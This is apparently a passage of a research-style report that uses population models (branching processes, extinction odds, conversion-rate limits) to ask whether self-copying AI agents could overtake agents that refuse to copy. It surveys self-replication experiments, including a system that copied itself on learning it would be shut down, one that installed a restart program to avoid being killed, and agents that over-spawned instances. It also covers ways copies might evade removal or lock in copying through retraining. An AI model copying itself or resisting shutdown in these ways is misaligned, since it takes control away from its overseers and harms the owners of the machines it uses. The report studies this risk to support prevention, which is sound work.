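Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, modelled short strands of genetic material that serve as templates for their own copies. Two strands of the same type can stick together, and a paired strand cannot replicate. As a type becomes more common, a larger share of its strands are paired. At high concentrations, its growth is proportional to the square root of its abundance rather than to the abundance itself. A population that starts at one and grows continuously at a weekly rate equal to its size passes a million in 14 weeks. If the rate equals the square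 root of its size, it takes 1,998 weeks, or about 38 years.

Types can coexist under this kind of growth because each type mainly limits its own growth. A common type slows down, while a rare one, whose strands seldom meet, still grows almost exponentially. Earlier theorists called this result the "survival of everybody". Some models implied that any number of types could persist, but these simpler models let growth per strand become infinite as a type became rare, so no type could die out. Kovács and colleagues show that when pairing is modelled explicitly, a type does disappear if its fastest possible growth is below the rate at which the whole community turns over.

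If one type's strands do not stick together when they meet, its growth per strand doesn't fall as it spreads. It can then grow exponentially, and every other type must be able to match its growth rate to survive. Kovács and colleagues illustrate this with ten types, one of which they make exponential in some runs. Its maximum growth rate is 2.0, and four of the other nine have lower maximum rates, so they cannot survive alongside it. The remaining five can, but if the total amount of genetic material rises, the whole increase goes to the exponential type. The five stay at their old concentrations, so their share of the total shrinks, and in a fluctuating environment they may die out by chance.

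Copying software could limit itself in a similar way if copies in one line competed mainly with each other. For instance, they might all depend on the same stolen account, so each new copy would leave less for the rest without affecting lines that use other accounts. General competition for hosts would not have this effect, because it slows every line equally. Kovács and colleagues make the same point about strands that pair with other types: slower growth protects diversity only if each type inhibits itself more than it inhibits others.

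Self-limitation among copiers would help refusers somewhat, because self-limiting lines would level off and leave hosts free for operators to fill. But it would not effectively prevent a line from establishing itself, because the line would still grow at full speed while it was rare. The benefit would also end once any line found a way to open a new account for each copy.

### Copying has to be inherited too

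So far this report has assumed that every copy of a copier is also a copier. If only a fraction q of copies inherit the tendency, a copier with reproduction number R leaves q × R copiers on average, and the lineage grows only if this product exceeds 1. That requires more than half of the copies to inherit the tendency if a copier makes an average of two before something removes it, and more than about 91 per cent if it makes only 1.1.

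Demographers have argued over this condition in humans, the original subject of Darwin's forecast. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues examined the claim that groups with large families must eventually dominate and make the world's population grow again. They counted only women, so replacement is one daughter per woman. If high-fertility women have F daughters each and a fraction p of those daughters also have high fertility, the group shrinks whenever p × F is below 1, provided nobody joins from outside.

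Their worked example does allow people to join the high-fertility group. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80 per cent of those daughters follow their mothers. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility pattern. The population still shrinks by about 1.3 per cent a generation, even though daughters strongly resemble their mothers and the high-fertility women are well above replacement. High-fertility women settle at about three quarters of the total, so they are the majority even as the population declines toward extinction.

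The condition is simpler for AI agents than for people. Low-fertility parents have some children, a few of whom may switch to high fertility, so Arenberg and colleagues need a longer formula. Refusers make no copies of themselves, so the longer formula reduces exactly to the short one.

Whether real groups meet the condition is an empirical question. Arenberg and colleagues found falling fertility in all but two of 48 mostly developing countries, and in each of 16 groups of Indian women divided by region, religion, education and rural or urban residence. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but their completed fertility fell by about a fifth between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans calling themselves religious also fell, from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019, so religious groups were not keeping all their children.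 Parents also pass on family size only weakly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that each additional sibling was associated with about 4 per cent higher fertility among people aged 40 and over. At that rate, someone with five more siblings than a neighbour would have only about a fifth more children.

Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa forecast the opposite using a model of cultural transmission calibrated to American and global data. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026), groups with both high fertility and high retention persist, gain share and eventually make the total population grow. The two papers' mathematics is compatible, but they differ over whether some group will keep enough of its children in the group for long enough, which Darwin's argument doesn't settle.

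Software changes the calculation in two ways, the first of which concerns removal. If only a fraction q of copies inherit the tendency to copy, the copiers' growth rate falls from b − d to qb − d, where b is the copying rate and d is the removal rate. If nothing removes copiers, they grow at any q above zero. With weekly copying and half the copies inheriting the tendency, they pass a million refusers in about 40 weeks instead of 20. Imperfect inheritance alone only delays copiers, but combined with removal it can stop them. At b = 0.693 and d = 0.4, the line grows if every copy inherits the tendency and shrinks if half do.

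The second is that a line of copiers also adds refusers whenever a copy fails to inherit the tendency to copy. This is a poor source of refusers for anybody who values the norm, since the line produces them only by producing copiers as well.

### Weights, prompts and memory

The likely value of q depends on where the tendency to copy is stored. Hintze points out that a language model cannot normally read its own weights. An agent with access to the file system can still copy the file that holds them, though. If training gave the agent a strong tendency to copy, the new copy will have it too, so q is close to 1.

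More often, copying may depend on what the agent has been told to do. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an agent that broke into another machine installed the weights there along with its prompt and its harness, the program through which a model issues commands. A successful copy could then repeat the process against a new target. Each copy received the prompt, so it had the instruction to replicate as well as the ability. If an agent copies only its weights and gives the new copy a different job, such as summarising a set of files, the copy may have no reason to replicate again.

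Even an exact copy of both weights and prompt may behave differently from the original. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a copy on an unfamiliar machine may interpret its instructions differently or conclude that the job is finished. Researchers can measure this by running many copies without further instruction and counting how many try to copy themselves again. The count should include failed attempts, because a copy that tries and fails has inherited the tendency and lacks only the opportunity. Its failure lowers R but does not change q.

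Working notes are the least reliable carrier of the instruction to self-copy. If one copy in ten deletes the instruction, only 12 per cent of unbroken chains of descent still have it after 20 generations. The line as a whole can still grow if each copier makes more than 1.11 copies on average.

Selection would then favour faithful copying. If a copier makes three copies and 40 per cent of them inherit the tendency to copy, it leaves 1.2 copiers. If another makes only 1.5 copies but 95 per cent inherit the tendency, it leaves 1.4, and its line will eventually be larger. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest", in which a type that reproduces quickly loses to a slower one because mutation ruins too many of its offspring. Harris reports that experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

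Harris also proves that when AI systems design their own successors, reproductive success need not rise and can even fall to zero, because a system may design something unlike itself. Success does converge on the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed minimum chance of starting a line of "locked" copies that stay just like it. Copying a weight file is an easy way to make such a copy. An early copier with unreliable notes may therefore be a weak opponent, but a descendant that writes the tendency to self-copy into its weights, for example by retraining itself, would be a much stronger one.

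Learning can also gradually eliminate the tendency. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations in which inherited behaviour is fixed with populations whose members learn and pass on what they have learned. When learning works well, the populations that learn adapt faster because they do not have to wait for a rare, well-suited type to multiply. But what the agents learn depends on how they judge success, and if they pursue the wrong target, searching harder only makes them reach it sooner.

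A line of copiers that learned from scores on its assigned tasks might find that copying wastes computing time and stop, which would be a mistake in terms of reproduction. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection can eventually correct such mistakes, though perhaps slowly. For copiers, the correction would come from any branches that had not learned to stop, since only those would still be making copies.

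Some agents may copy themselves without copying a model. Such an agent can copy its notes and harness to a new machine and keep calling a model that a company runs on its own servers. If the company retrains that model to refuse, q may fall close to zero for every copy on the same day, whereas no mutation affects every member of a biological population at once. A line that carried its own weights would be unaffected.

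## Whether one replicator is enough

The growth equation for copiers, dC/dt = (b − d)C, treats their number as continuous. For a single copier whose line doubles every week, it gives about 1.1 copiers after the first day. But real copiers come in whole numbers, and if the first one's machine crashes before it has made a copy, the line ends, however fast such lines grow on average. The argument's fourth premise, that one copier is enough to start a lasting line, is therefore a claim about probability.

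### The odds for a single line

The standard tool for this question is the branching process, a model in which each member of a line leaves a random number of offspring, independently of the others. Francis Galton and Henry William Watson used it in the 1870s to study how surnames die out.

Suppose each copier makes copies at a constant rate b and is removed at a constant rate d. Let x be the probability that a line starting with one copier eventually dies out.

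1. Either something removes the copier before it makes a copy, with probability d/(b + d), or it makes a copy first, with probability b/(b + d).
2. Removal ends the line.
3. A copy leaves two copiers, each in the position the first one started from. The line now dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability x².

Together these give

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × x².

Multiplying through by b + d and rearranging gives (x − 1)(bx − d) = 0, so x is either 1 or d/b.

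The smaller solution is the right one. We can see this by starting from x = 0, since no line is extinct before anything has happened, and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side. When b is twice d, the values run 0.333, 0.407, 0.444 and level off at 0.5, which is d/b, so they never reach 1. If b is no larger than d, the smaller solution is 1, so the line is certain to die out, even when births and removals balance exactly.

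A line survives with probability 1 − 1/R when R, the reproduction number b/d, is above 1. In the earlier example where copiers took nearly three years to outnumber a million refusers, b was 0.693 and d was 0.6 per week. That makes R only 1.155, so 87 per cent of such lines die out. The surviving lines eventually average about seven times the size predicted by the growth equation, because the equation's average includes the lines that died out.

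The risk of chance extinction falls quickly as a line grows. With n copiers running, extinction requires all n of their lines to fail, which has probability (1/R)^n. The risk drops below 1 per cent at 12 copiers if R = 1.5, and at 49 if R = 1.1. In practice, a line is established once it has enough copiers to make chance extinction unlikely, and that number depends heavily on how far R is above 1.

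### Haldane's approximation

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked the same question in 1927 about a new mutation in a large population. If its carriers leave an average of 1 + s offspring and s is small, the mutation has a probability of about 2s of becoming established. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage is therefore lost about 49 times out of 50, even though selection favours it.

Haldane's figure applies when the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution. If copying and removal happen at constant rates, the number follows a geometric distribution instead. This is more spread out, because some copiers last a long time and make many copies, while many others are removed before making any. At R = 2, a third of copiers make no copies under the geometric distribution, compared with 14 per cent under the Poisson. When s is small, the extra spread roughly halves the chance of establishment,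 to about s.

| R | Chance of survival, geometric offspring (constant rates) | Chance of survival, Poisson offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |

Haldane's rule gives 20 per cent at R = 1.1, close to the exact Poisson value, but it is useless at R = 1.5, where it gives 100 per cent.

In practice, the number of copies each copier makes may vary even more than the geometric distribution allows. If one machine in a hundred gives access to a large network and the rest offer no route to other machines, most of the copying will come from the few copiers that reach a well-connected machine. Some diseases spread this way, with a small number of patients causing most of the infections. Most introductions of such a disease die out, but the few that don't can grow explosively.

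### Trying again

None of this protects the norm for long if copiers keep appearing. At R = 2 with constant rates, each new line has an even chance of dying out, so the chance that ten independent introductions all fail is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. For a weaker copier with R = 1.1, the chance that all ten fail is 39 per cent, and it takes eleven introductions on average to produce a line that lasts.

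Treating the attempts as independent is a strong assumption. If the first failed line leads people to fix the weakness it used, the second will face worse odds. Ten lines that depend on the same hosting company may all end the day the company notices, in which case ten attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. The number of attempts would depend on how many agents might become copiers, which is covered in "How reliable prevention must be, and for how long".

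So premise 4 is false for any particular copier, even a fairly good one. The argument doesn't need it if R is above 1 and copiers keep appearing independently. If R is below 1, every line eventually dies out, however many copiers appear, unless something changes along the way.

### Lines that cannot replace themselves

A line with R below 1 still makes copies before it ends. The first copier makes R copies on average, those make R² between them, the next generation numbers R³, and so on. The average total, counting the first copier, is

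T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying T by R gives the same sum without its first term, so RT = T − 1 and

T = 1/(1 − R).

The average outbreak is 2 copiers at R = 0.5, 5 at R = 0.8, 20 at R = 0.95 and 100 at R = 0.99. Lowering R from 0.99 to 0.8 therefore cuts the average outbreak to a twentieth of its size, even though every line eventually dies out at either value.

Lines vary widely around the average. With constant rates and R = 0.8, 56 per cent of lines never get beyond the first copier, while one or two in a hundred reach fifty members or more. Finding fifty copies of an agent on other people's machines therefore doesn't show that R is above 1. Each extra member is also another chance for a better copier to arise (see "How enforcement fails, and whether enforcers should copy").

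### Why the first copier may do worse

The formulas above treat the first copier as no worse off than the thousandth. In several realistic cases it would be.

Copiers may need each other. Ecologists call it an Allee effect when individuals do worse in small populations, for instance because they can't find mates or defend themselves. A model too large for one cheap device has to run across several, and without spares, losing any one of them stops the copy. If a copy runs on fifteen devices that each have a 5 per cent chance of dropping out in a given week, it has only a 46 per cent chance of keeping them all that week. A large population of copies could keep spare devices ready, but the first copier has none. R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, may then be below 1 for a single copy and above 1 for a hundred, so that only a big release, or a very lucky small one, would spread.

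A copier that rents a server also has to earn the rent before its money runs out, and whenever it makes a copy, it must either share its savings or leave the copy with nothing. If it steals computing capacity instead, it avoids the rent, but the owner may notice the theft. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested these abilities separately in a set of tasks called RepliBench. In results that predate the 2026 experiments, the best models did consistently well at obtaining computing capacity but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. Losing access counts as removal in the branching process, so a model that struggles to keep access has a high d even if it is good at everything else.

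Detection could also end a line. Suppose each copier has a 1 per cent chance per week of exposing the whole line, so that somebody traces and removes every member. A line that doubles weekly has 64 members after six weeks, and the chance that it has been exposed by then is 47 per cent. After eight weeks the chance is 92 per cent. Because this risk grows with the size of the line, a line can pass the usual threshold for establishment and still be wiped out. The calculation assumes that somebody is looking and can find all the copies, and neither is guaranteed.

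Later generations of a replicator can be better at copying themselves than earlier ones. In an Anthropic experiment, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and success at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). If R rose in proportion, a line that began at 0.9 would reach 1.7. Such a line would probably die out in its first few generations, but if it survived them by luck, its chances would improve sharply.

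### Copying onto cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman reported the notes experiment as part of a larger study in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026). They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities in AI models. They wanted to know whether small models that anyone can download could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. No company controls where such models run, so no one could shut a replicator down from a central point.

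The researchers tested parts of the process separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), these ranged from a small development board to a gaming graphics card. In a second test, a 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. People, not the model, set up this arrangement, and it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or a few words every ten seconds.

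The third test covered the whole cycle, on an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete it. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

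The target machines in this last test required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes another simplification, which matters more for the evolutionary argument. The emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. It copied a different model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than itself. Models of that size could not yet do the job alone, so the chain would have stopped if somebody had switched off the server.

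Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, went further and wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, which had explicit instructions to spread. These are good reasons not to treat the result of four trials out of five as a forecast. They are weaker objections to the hardware test, which showed that small models can already adapt to unfamiliar machines, something ordinary malware does badly.

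Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026) explains that this estimate extends a trend in a general capability index, on which open models below 30 billion parameters have gained about 13.7 points a year. The index does not measure the ability to self-copy, so a small model could reach GLM-5.2's score and still fail to copy itself, or could copy itself with a lower score.

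### Copying between powerful machines

The study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American lab, used stronger hardware and came closer to producing a real self-replicator. Each copy received the prompt along with the weights. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on one data-centre chip, copied itself to another machine in 33 per cent of attempts. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* puts the best success rate a year earlier at 6 per cent.

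The 81 per cent comes from a model installing Qwen on the target machine, because Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights. If the new copy runs on Qwen alone, the next generation will succeed at Qwen's rate, not Claude's. If it keeps calling Claude over the internet, Anthropic can cut it off. For a self-contained lineage, the relevant figure is the 33 per cent for the model that copied itself.

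That model also made a chain of copies. According to Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year*, it moved between machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 50 minutes per copy. Nobody was monitoring the machines, and the researchers had deliberately made them vulnerable. Palisade's public simulator extends the measured rates to 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling every 53 minutes. The lab rightly presents this as an upper bound, since it requires thousands of unguarded machines with expensive chips, which organisations tend to protect best.

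Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) followed a line of copies for longer in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They released an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, on an isolated network of 33 hosts with common security weaknesses and let it run for a week. Over 15 runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 hosts, with a mean of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven. Counting the starting machine, the number of infected machines doubled about every 1.6 days on average, including the period when growth slowed as targets ran out. Only machines with graphics processors could run the language model. Copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines, so they depended on other copies, much as the Allee effect describes.

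A test in a closed network cannot show whether R is above 1, however well the worm spreads. Every instance except the first has exactly one parent, so 21 instances have made 20 copies, an average just below 1, and the average for any finite family tree is likewise below 1. R depends on how many copies the early instances make while targets are still plentiful, and on how quickly they are removed.

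Hintze's tiny language models, which passed on copying errors over three generations, are even further from a lineage that could survive outside a sandbox. Their sandbox supplies whatever they do not make themselves and extracts the offspring's program from the parent.

### From a success rate to R

R is the chance that a copying attempt succeeds multiplied by the number of attempts a copier makes before something removes it. At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copier replaces itself if it gets about three attempts. At 6 per cent, it needs 17. If each attempt takes 50 minutes, a copier in conditions like Palisade's would need to last only two and a half hours to make three attempts.

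Both numbers would be different on the open internet. Suppose that one machine in a hundred is as vulnerable as the ones in the test, and that a copier can't tell which until it has tried. It then needs about 300 attempts, which would take ten and a half days at the same pace. Nobody has measured how common suitable machines are for such an agent, or how long a copy would last on a machine whose owner wants it gone. The experiments measured the copying rate under favourable conditions, but they didn't measure the removal rate, d. If nothing removes copies, d is zero and only the supply of hosts limits R.

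Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to be slow, "with a doubling time of days". The hardware limits its speed. Huxiu reports that setting up a model once, at the speed of the TV boxes, would take 71 to 150 hours, or roughly three to six days. If each new copy needed only one set-up and every set-up succeeded, the number of copies would double in that time. At the first generation's 45 per cent success rate, doubling would take between five and a half and twelve days, and each copy would have to last one to two weeks on average to replace itself.

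A doubling time does not reveal R. With constant rates, the two are linked by

R = 1 + 0.693 × L/D,

where L is how long a copier lasts on average and D is the doubling time. A line that doubles every three days has R = 7.9 if its members last a month and R = 1.7 if they last three days. The first would survive from a single copier 87 per cent of the time, the second only 41 per cent. Nor can an estimated doubling time be evidence that R exceeds 1, because a line below replacement doesn't double at all. The estimate describes how fast a replicator would spread if it could sustain itself.

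Even a successful line of this kind would have little computing power for its size. Wallstreetcn describes Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that controlled more than two million machines at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. If each copy needed fifteen devices, two million could hold about 133,000 copies. A line that doubled every three days would fill them in about seven weeks. Together the devices would have the computing power of roughly 40 H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what one large data centre has. Such copiers could outnumber a modest population of refusers but still be unable to do much of the work that refusers do.

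### Evidence from outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence of a self-sustaining population of AI copiers. Sourbut (2026) wrote in October, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, that AI agents had broken into outside systems and out of the environments meant to contain them, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Zhou and Freeman agree: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

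Ordinary software has already had R above 1. Guan and colleagues recall the WannaCry worm of 2017, which encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. To spread that far from a small start, it must have had R well above 1 for a while. WannaCry used a fixed method of attack, and people could stop it by patching the weaknesses it relied on. An AI copier is much larger and needs far more computing power, which lowers b, but it may find another way in when one closes. It is hard to say from the present evidence which of these differences matters more.

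Criminals may be the first to seriously test whether one replicator is enough. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about people using AI agents to automate known attacks than about agents acting alone. If a self-copying agent dies out, a criminal can release it again, perhaps after improving it, so the odds that a single lineage survives would be a poor guide to whether one eventually does. Repeated releases can also keep copies running even when each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average (R below 1). To find out whether the population sustains itself, investigators would have to trace which copy made which, or stop the releases and see whether the copies disappear.

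## How reliable prevention must be, and for how long

If nothing can stop a line of copiers once it is established, copiers need to succeed only once, however many times they fail. The norm's survival therefore depends on how often refusers turn into copiers.

### The highest rate the norm can bear

Call the change from refuser to copier a conversion, whether it comes from retraining, a rewritten instruction or an unusual task. Let N be the number of agents, u the chance that any one of them converts in a given year, p the chance that a new copier's line becomes established, and T the number of years the norm has to last. The expected number of established lines is

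N × u × p × T.

If conversions are independent of one another, the chance of at least one established line is 1 − e^(−NupT), which almost equals NupT when that number is small. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent therefore means keeping NupT below about 0.01. For a million agents over ten years, with p = 0.5, that gives

u < 0.01 / (1,000,000 × 0.5 × 10) = 0.000000002,

or two conversions per billion agent-years. At that rate, the whole population would produce one copier every 500 years. If each agent handles 100 tasks a day, no more than about one task in 18 trillion can end in a conversion.

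Accepting a 10 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent makes the limit about ten times looser. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.05 has the same effect and, if copying and removal rates are constant, requires reducing R from 2 to about 1.05. Enforcement that kept R below 1 would make p zero and remove the limit. Growth in the number of agents tightens the limit. A population that starts at a million and doubles every year accumulates about a billion agent-years in a decade, compared with ten million if it stayed at a million, and the limit falls to two conversions per hundred billion agent-years.

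Because u is an average, a few badly run agents can use up the whole allowance. If 999 of every thousand agents never convert and the other one works with careless instructions and broad permissions, the conversion rate among those exceptions still has to stay below two per million a year. People who deliberately build self-copying agents add to the risk no matter how low u is, because u covers only agents that follow the norm to begin with.

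### What a clean record can show

If nobody has seen a conversion in n agent-years, then by a standard statistical rule we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per agent-year. Showing that the rate is below two per billion agent-years would therefore take 1.5 billion agent-years without a conversion. A million agents would need 1,500 years to accumulate that many.

A decade without incident among a million agents rules out only rates above three per ten million. If the true rate were just under that figure, the next decade would bring 1.5 established lines on average, with a 78 per cent chance of at least one.

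Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to evaluate complex AI systems "phenotypically", by how they behave, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to catch. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. But a dog breeder can tolerate one vicious puppy in a thousand. The comparison shows that selecting on behaviour can make a trait rare, whereas the norm requires a trait to be absent across billions of agent-years.

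Testers can put agents in situations that tempt them to copy themselves, where a weak disposition will show up in hundreds of trials instead of billions. To estimate u from the results, they would also need to know how often such situations arise in ordinary use, and they would need to have thought of the right situations to test.

### The Fudan experiment

Published experiments on self-copying report much higher numbers, which are easy to mistake for u. In the best-known experiment, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each at copying themselves (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Eleven succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70 per cent of its attempts.

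Each system combined an open-weight model, released between May 2024 and January 2025, with a program that let it run commands. The prompt contained the instruction to "Replicate yourself as a new running instance" on a second machine, along with that machine's address and access credentials. The system had to work out how to move its weights and code across, install missing software, and start both the model and the program around it. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary packages off the installation list. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy was running and answered a tester's greeting.

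Eleven of the 32 systems, therefore, could copy themselves when told to and given somewhere to go. Pan and colleagues present this as evidence of capability, not propensity. They also recommend that developers train later models to reject such requests "instead of always agreeing to do self-replication". These systems did not refuse the request, so the experiment could not measure how often a system that normally refuses would comply.

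The units don't match either. The value u is a chance per agent per year of ordinary work, while 11 out of 32 is a proportion that isn't tied to any period of time. Treating it as a yearly rate would imply that a million agents start about 344,000 lines of copiers every year.

The experiment also did not show that the copies would go on to replicate. Each new copy started up as an agent waiting for a task, and the only message it received was a greeting. Unless someone gave it the same instruction its parent had received, it had no reason to copy itself.

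Pan and colleagues also tested one system, built on Qwen2.5-72B, without directly instructing it to replicate. Its task was to keep the system operating and preserve running processes through an upgrade, and it read a notice that its version would be permanently shut down and replaced. It copied itself to another machine. Müller and colleagues cite this study for the claim that AI systems have replicated without an explicit prompt, which is true of this test. But the instruction to keep the system running comes close to asking for a copy, and one success by one system doesn't show how often systems would do this.

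In another test, the researchers told the same system to prevent its process from being killed, and it installed a program that restarted it whenever someone stopped it. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) links the figure of 11 out of 32 to prompts of that kind, but the figure came from the direct instruction to replicate.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring propensity. It tested 21 models without telling any of them to replicate. In one scenario, the agent ran an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as requests surged. It could start more instances of itself to share the load, and the researchers counted how often it started more than the task required. More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to start too many. Replicating took one routine command inside a test cluster, so an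 agent that started too many instances wasted resources but did not escape or break a rule against copying.

Replication rates also varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions. When the instructions forbade the agent to consume the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from replicating in all ten trials to none, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from nine to two. Claude Sonnet 4, the later Claude model, replicated in all ten with or without that instruction, so a developer who had tested only the earlier model would have been wrong to assume that its restraint would carry over.

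### Agents that share weights

The same results cast doubt on the assumption that agents convert independently. Zhang and colleagues' main results for this scenario cover ten trials of each of 13 set-ups (some models appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning). Agents started too many instances in 45 per cent of all trials. If every trial were an independent draw at that rate, only about one set-up in 330 would behave the same way in all ten. Seven of the 13 did, with three starting too many instances every time and four never doing so.

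A million agents that run on twenty different models may therefore be closer to twenty independent trials than to a million. Suppose a million agents all run on one model, and u is one in a million. If the agents were independent, they would produce one conversion a year on average, and the chance of at least one in any year would be 63 per cent. In the extreme case, where agents with the same weights either all convert or none do, the chance of any conversion in a given year is one in a million.

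But when that failure comes, a million copiers appear at once, on a million hosts. If R is even slightly above 1, bad luck cannot realistically end them all, so p is practically 1. They also avoid any handicap of being alone, such as having no spare devices to replace one that drops out.

The calculation for this case replaces N with K, the number of groups that fail as a unit, and u with g, the yearly chance that a group fails. With twenty models, ten years and a 1 per cent risk,

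g < 0.01 / (20 × 10) = 0.00005,

or one failure per 20,000 model-years. This is 25,000 times looser than the limit for independent agents. It is still far beyond what anyone could confirm by watching twenty models for a few years.

Each new model is another chance for the flaw to appear. If twenty developers each release four models a year, there will be 800 releases in a decade. Suppose each release has the same independent chance of carrying the flaw. To keep the chance of any flawed release in that decade below 1%, the chance for each release can be no more than about one in 80,000. Under this assumption, the danger grows with the number of releases, and it makes little difference whether each model runs as a thousand agents or a million.

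Real agents lie somewhere between the two extremes, because agents with identical weights still receive different prompts, tools and notes. Air and colleagues varied how they framed the request to hack a server and copy a model to it. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, while Claude Opus 4 refused in none of 36. So agents that share weights don't always act alike, at least when the model is only weakly disposed to refuse. But a prompt that defeats a model's training can circulate online and reach thousands of its agents within days, and those agents would then tend to fail together even if they had been doing different jobs.

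Astronomers have had a similar argument about extraterrestrial civilisations. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler held that if such civilisations were common, their probes would be here by now. Tipler's probes would copy themselves at each star they reached. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the argument requires only one civilisation to decide to send them. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered that a wise and cautious civilisation would never build such machines. According to the forum post *Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, they feared that a mutation might remove any limit on the probes' reproduction.

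*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) reports that neither side clearly won the debate between Hart and Tipler and Sagan and Newman. Hart and Tipler treat civilisations as independent trials, so the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be an exception. Sagan and Newman's argument requires every civilisation to reach the same conclusion without having met the others. Agents trained together have a much better reason to agree than civilisations that have never met, though the agents' developers may not.

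### A risk that lasts for ever

All the limits so far are for ten years. Over a long enough period, any constant yearly risk makes failure nearly certain. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a century without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and the chance of a millennium without one is about one in 23,000. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent only delays failure, making the norm last about a hundred times as long on average.

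For the norm to have a real chance of lasting for ever, the risk has to keep falling, and fast enough. If the risk is r₁ in the first year, r₂ in the second and so on, the chance of never failing is

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

As long as failure is not certain in any single year, this product stays above zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

Suppose the annual risk that the norm fails starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on. Call the sum of these risks S. Multiplying S by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term, so S − 0.9S = 1 per cent, and S = 10 per cent. The chance that the norm never fails is then about 90 per cent. More than half of the total risk falls in the first seven years.

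If the risk falls more slowly, from 1 per cent in the first year to a half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. But after a million years the sum is still only 14 per cent, and the chance of having had no failure is 87 per cent. Whether the sum is finite determines only what happens in the limit, and people making decisions about AI agents should care much more about the size of the risk over the next few decades.

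The risk might not fall at all. While it is small, the yearly risk is roughly N × u × p. If the number of agents doubles every year, u × p has to shrink by 55 per cent a year for the yearly risk to fall by a tenth. Better training could lower u, and fixing the weaknesses that copiers exploit could lower p. But more capable models seem to raise p. In Air and colleagues' tests, success rose steeply from one Claude model to the next.

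### Breeding or going feral

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry demand absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction because of how selection works, not because of a count of agent-years. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that any imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

The argument from selection applies only once there are copiers that vary. The reliability calculation applies earlier, while every agent still refuses to copy itself, and it would hold even if copies never varied. Someone could accept either argument for near-perfect prevention and reject the other.

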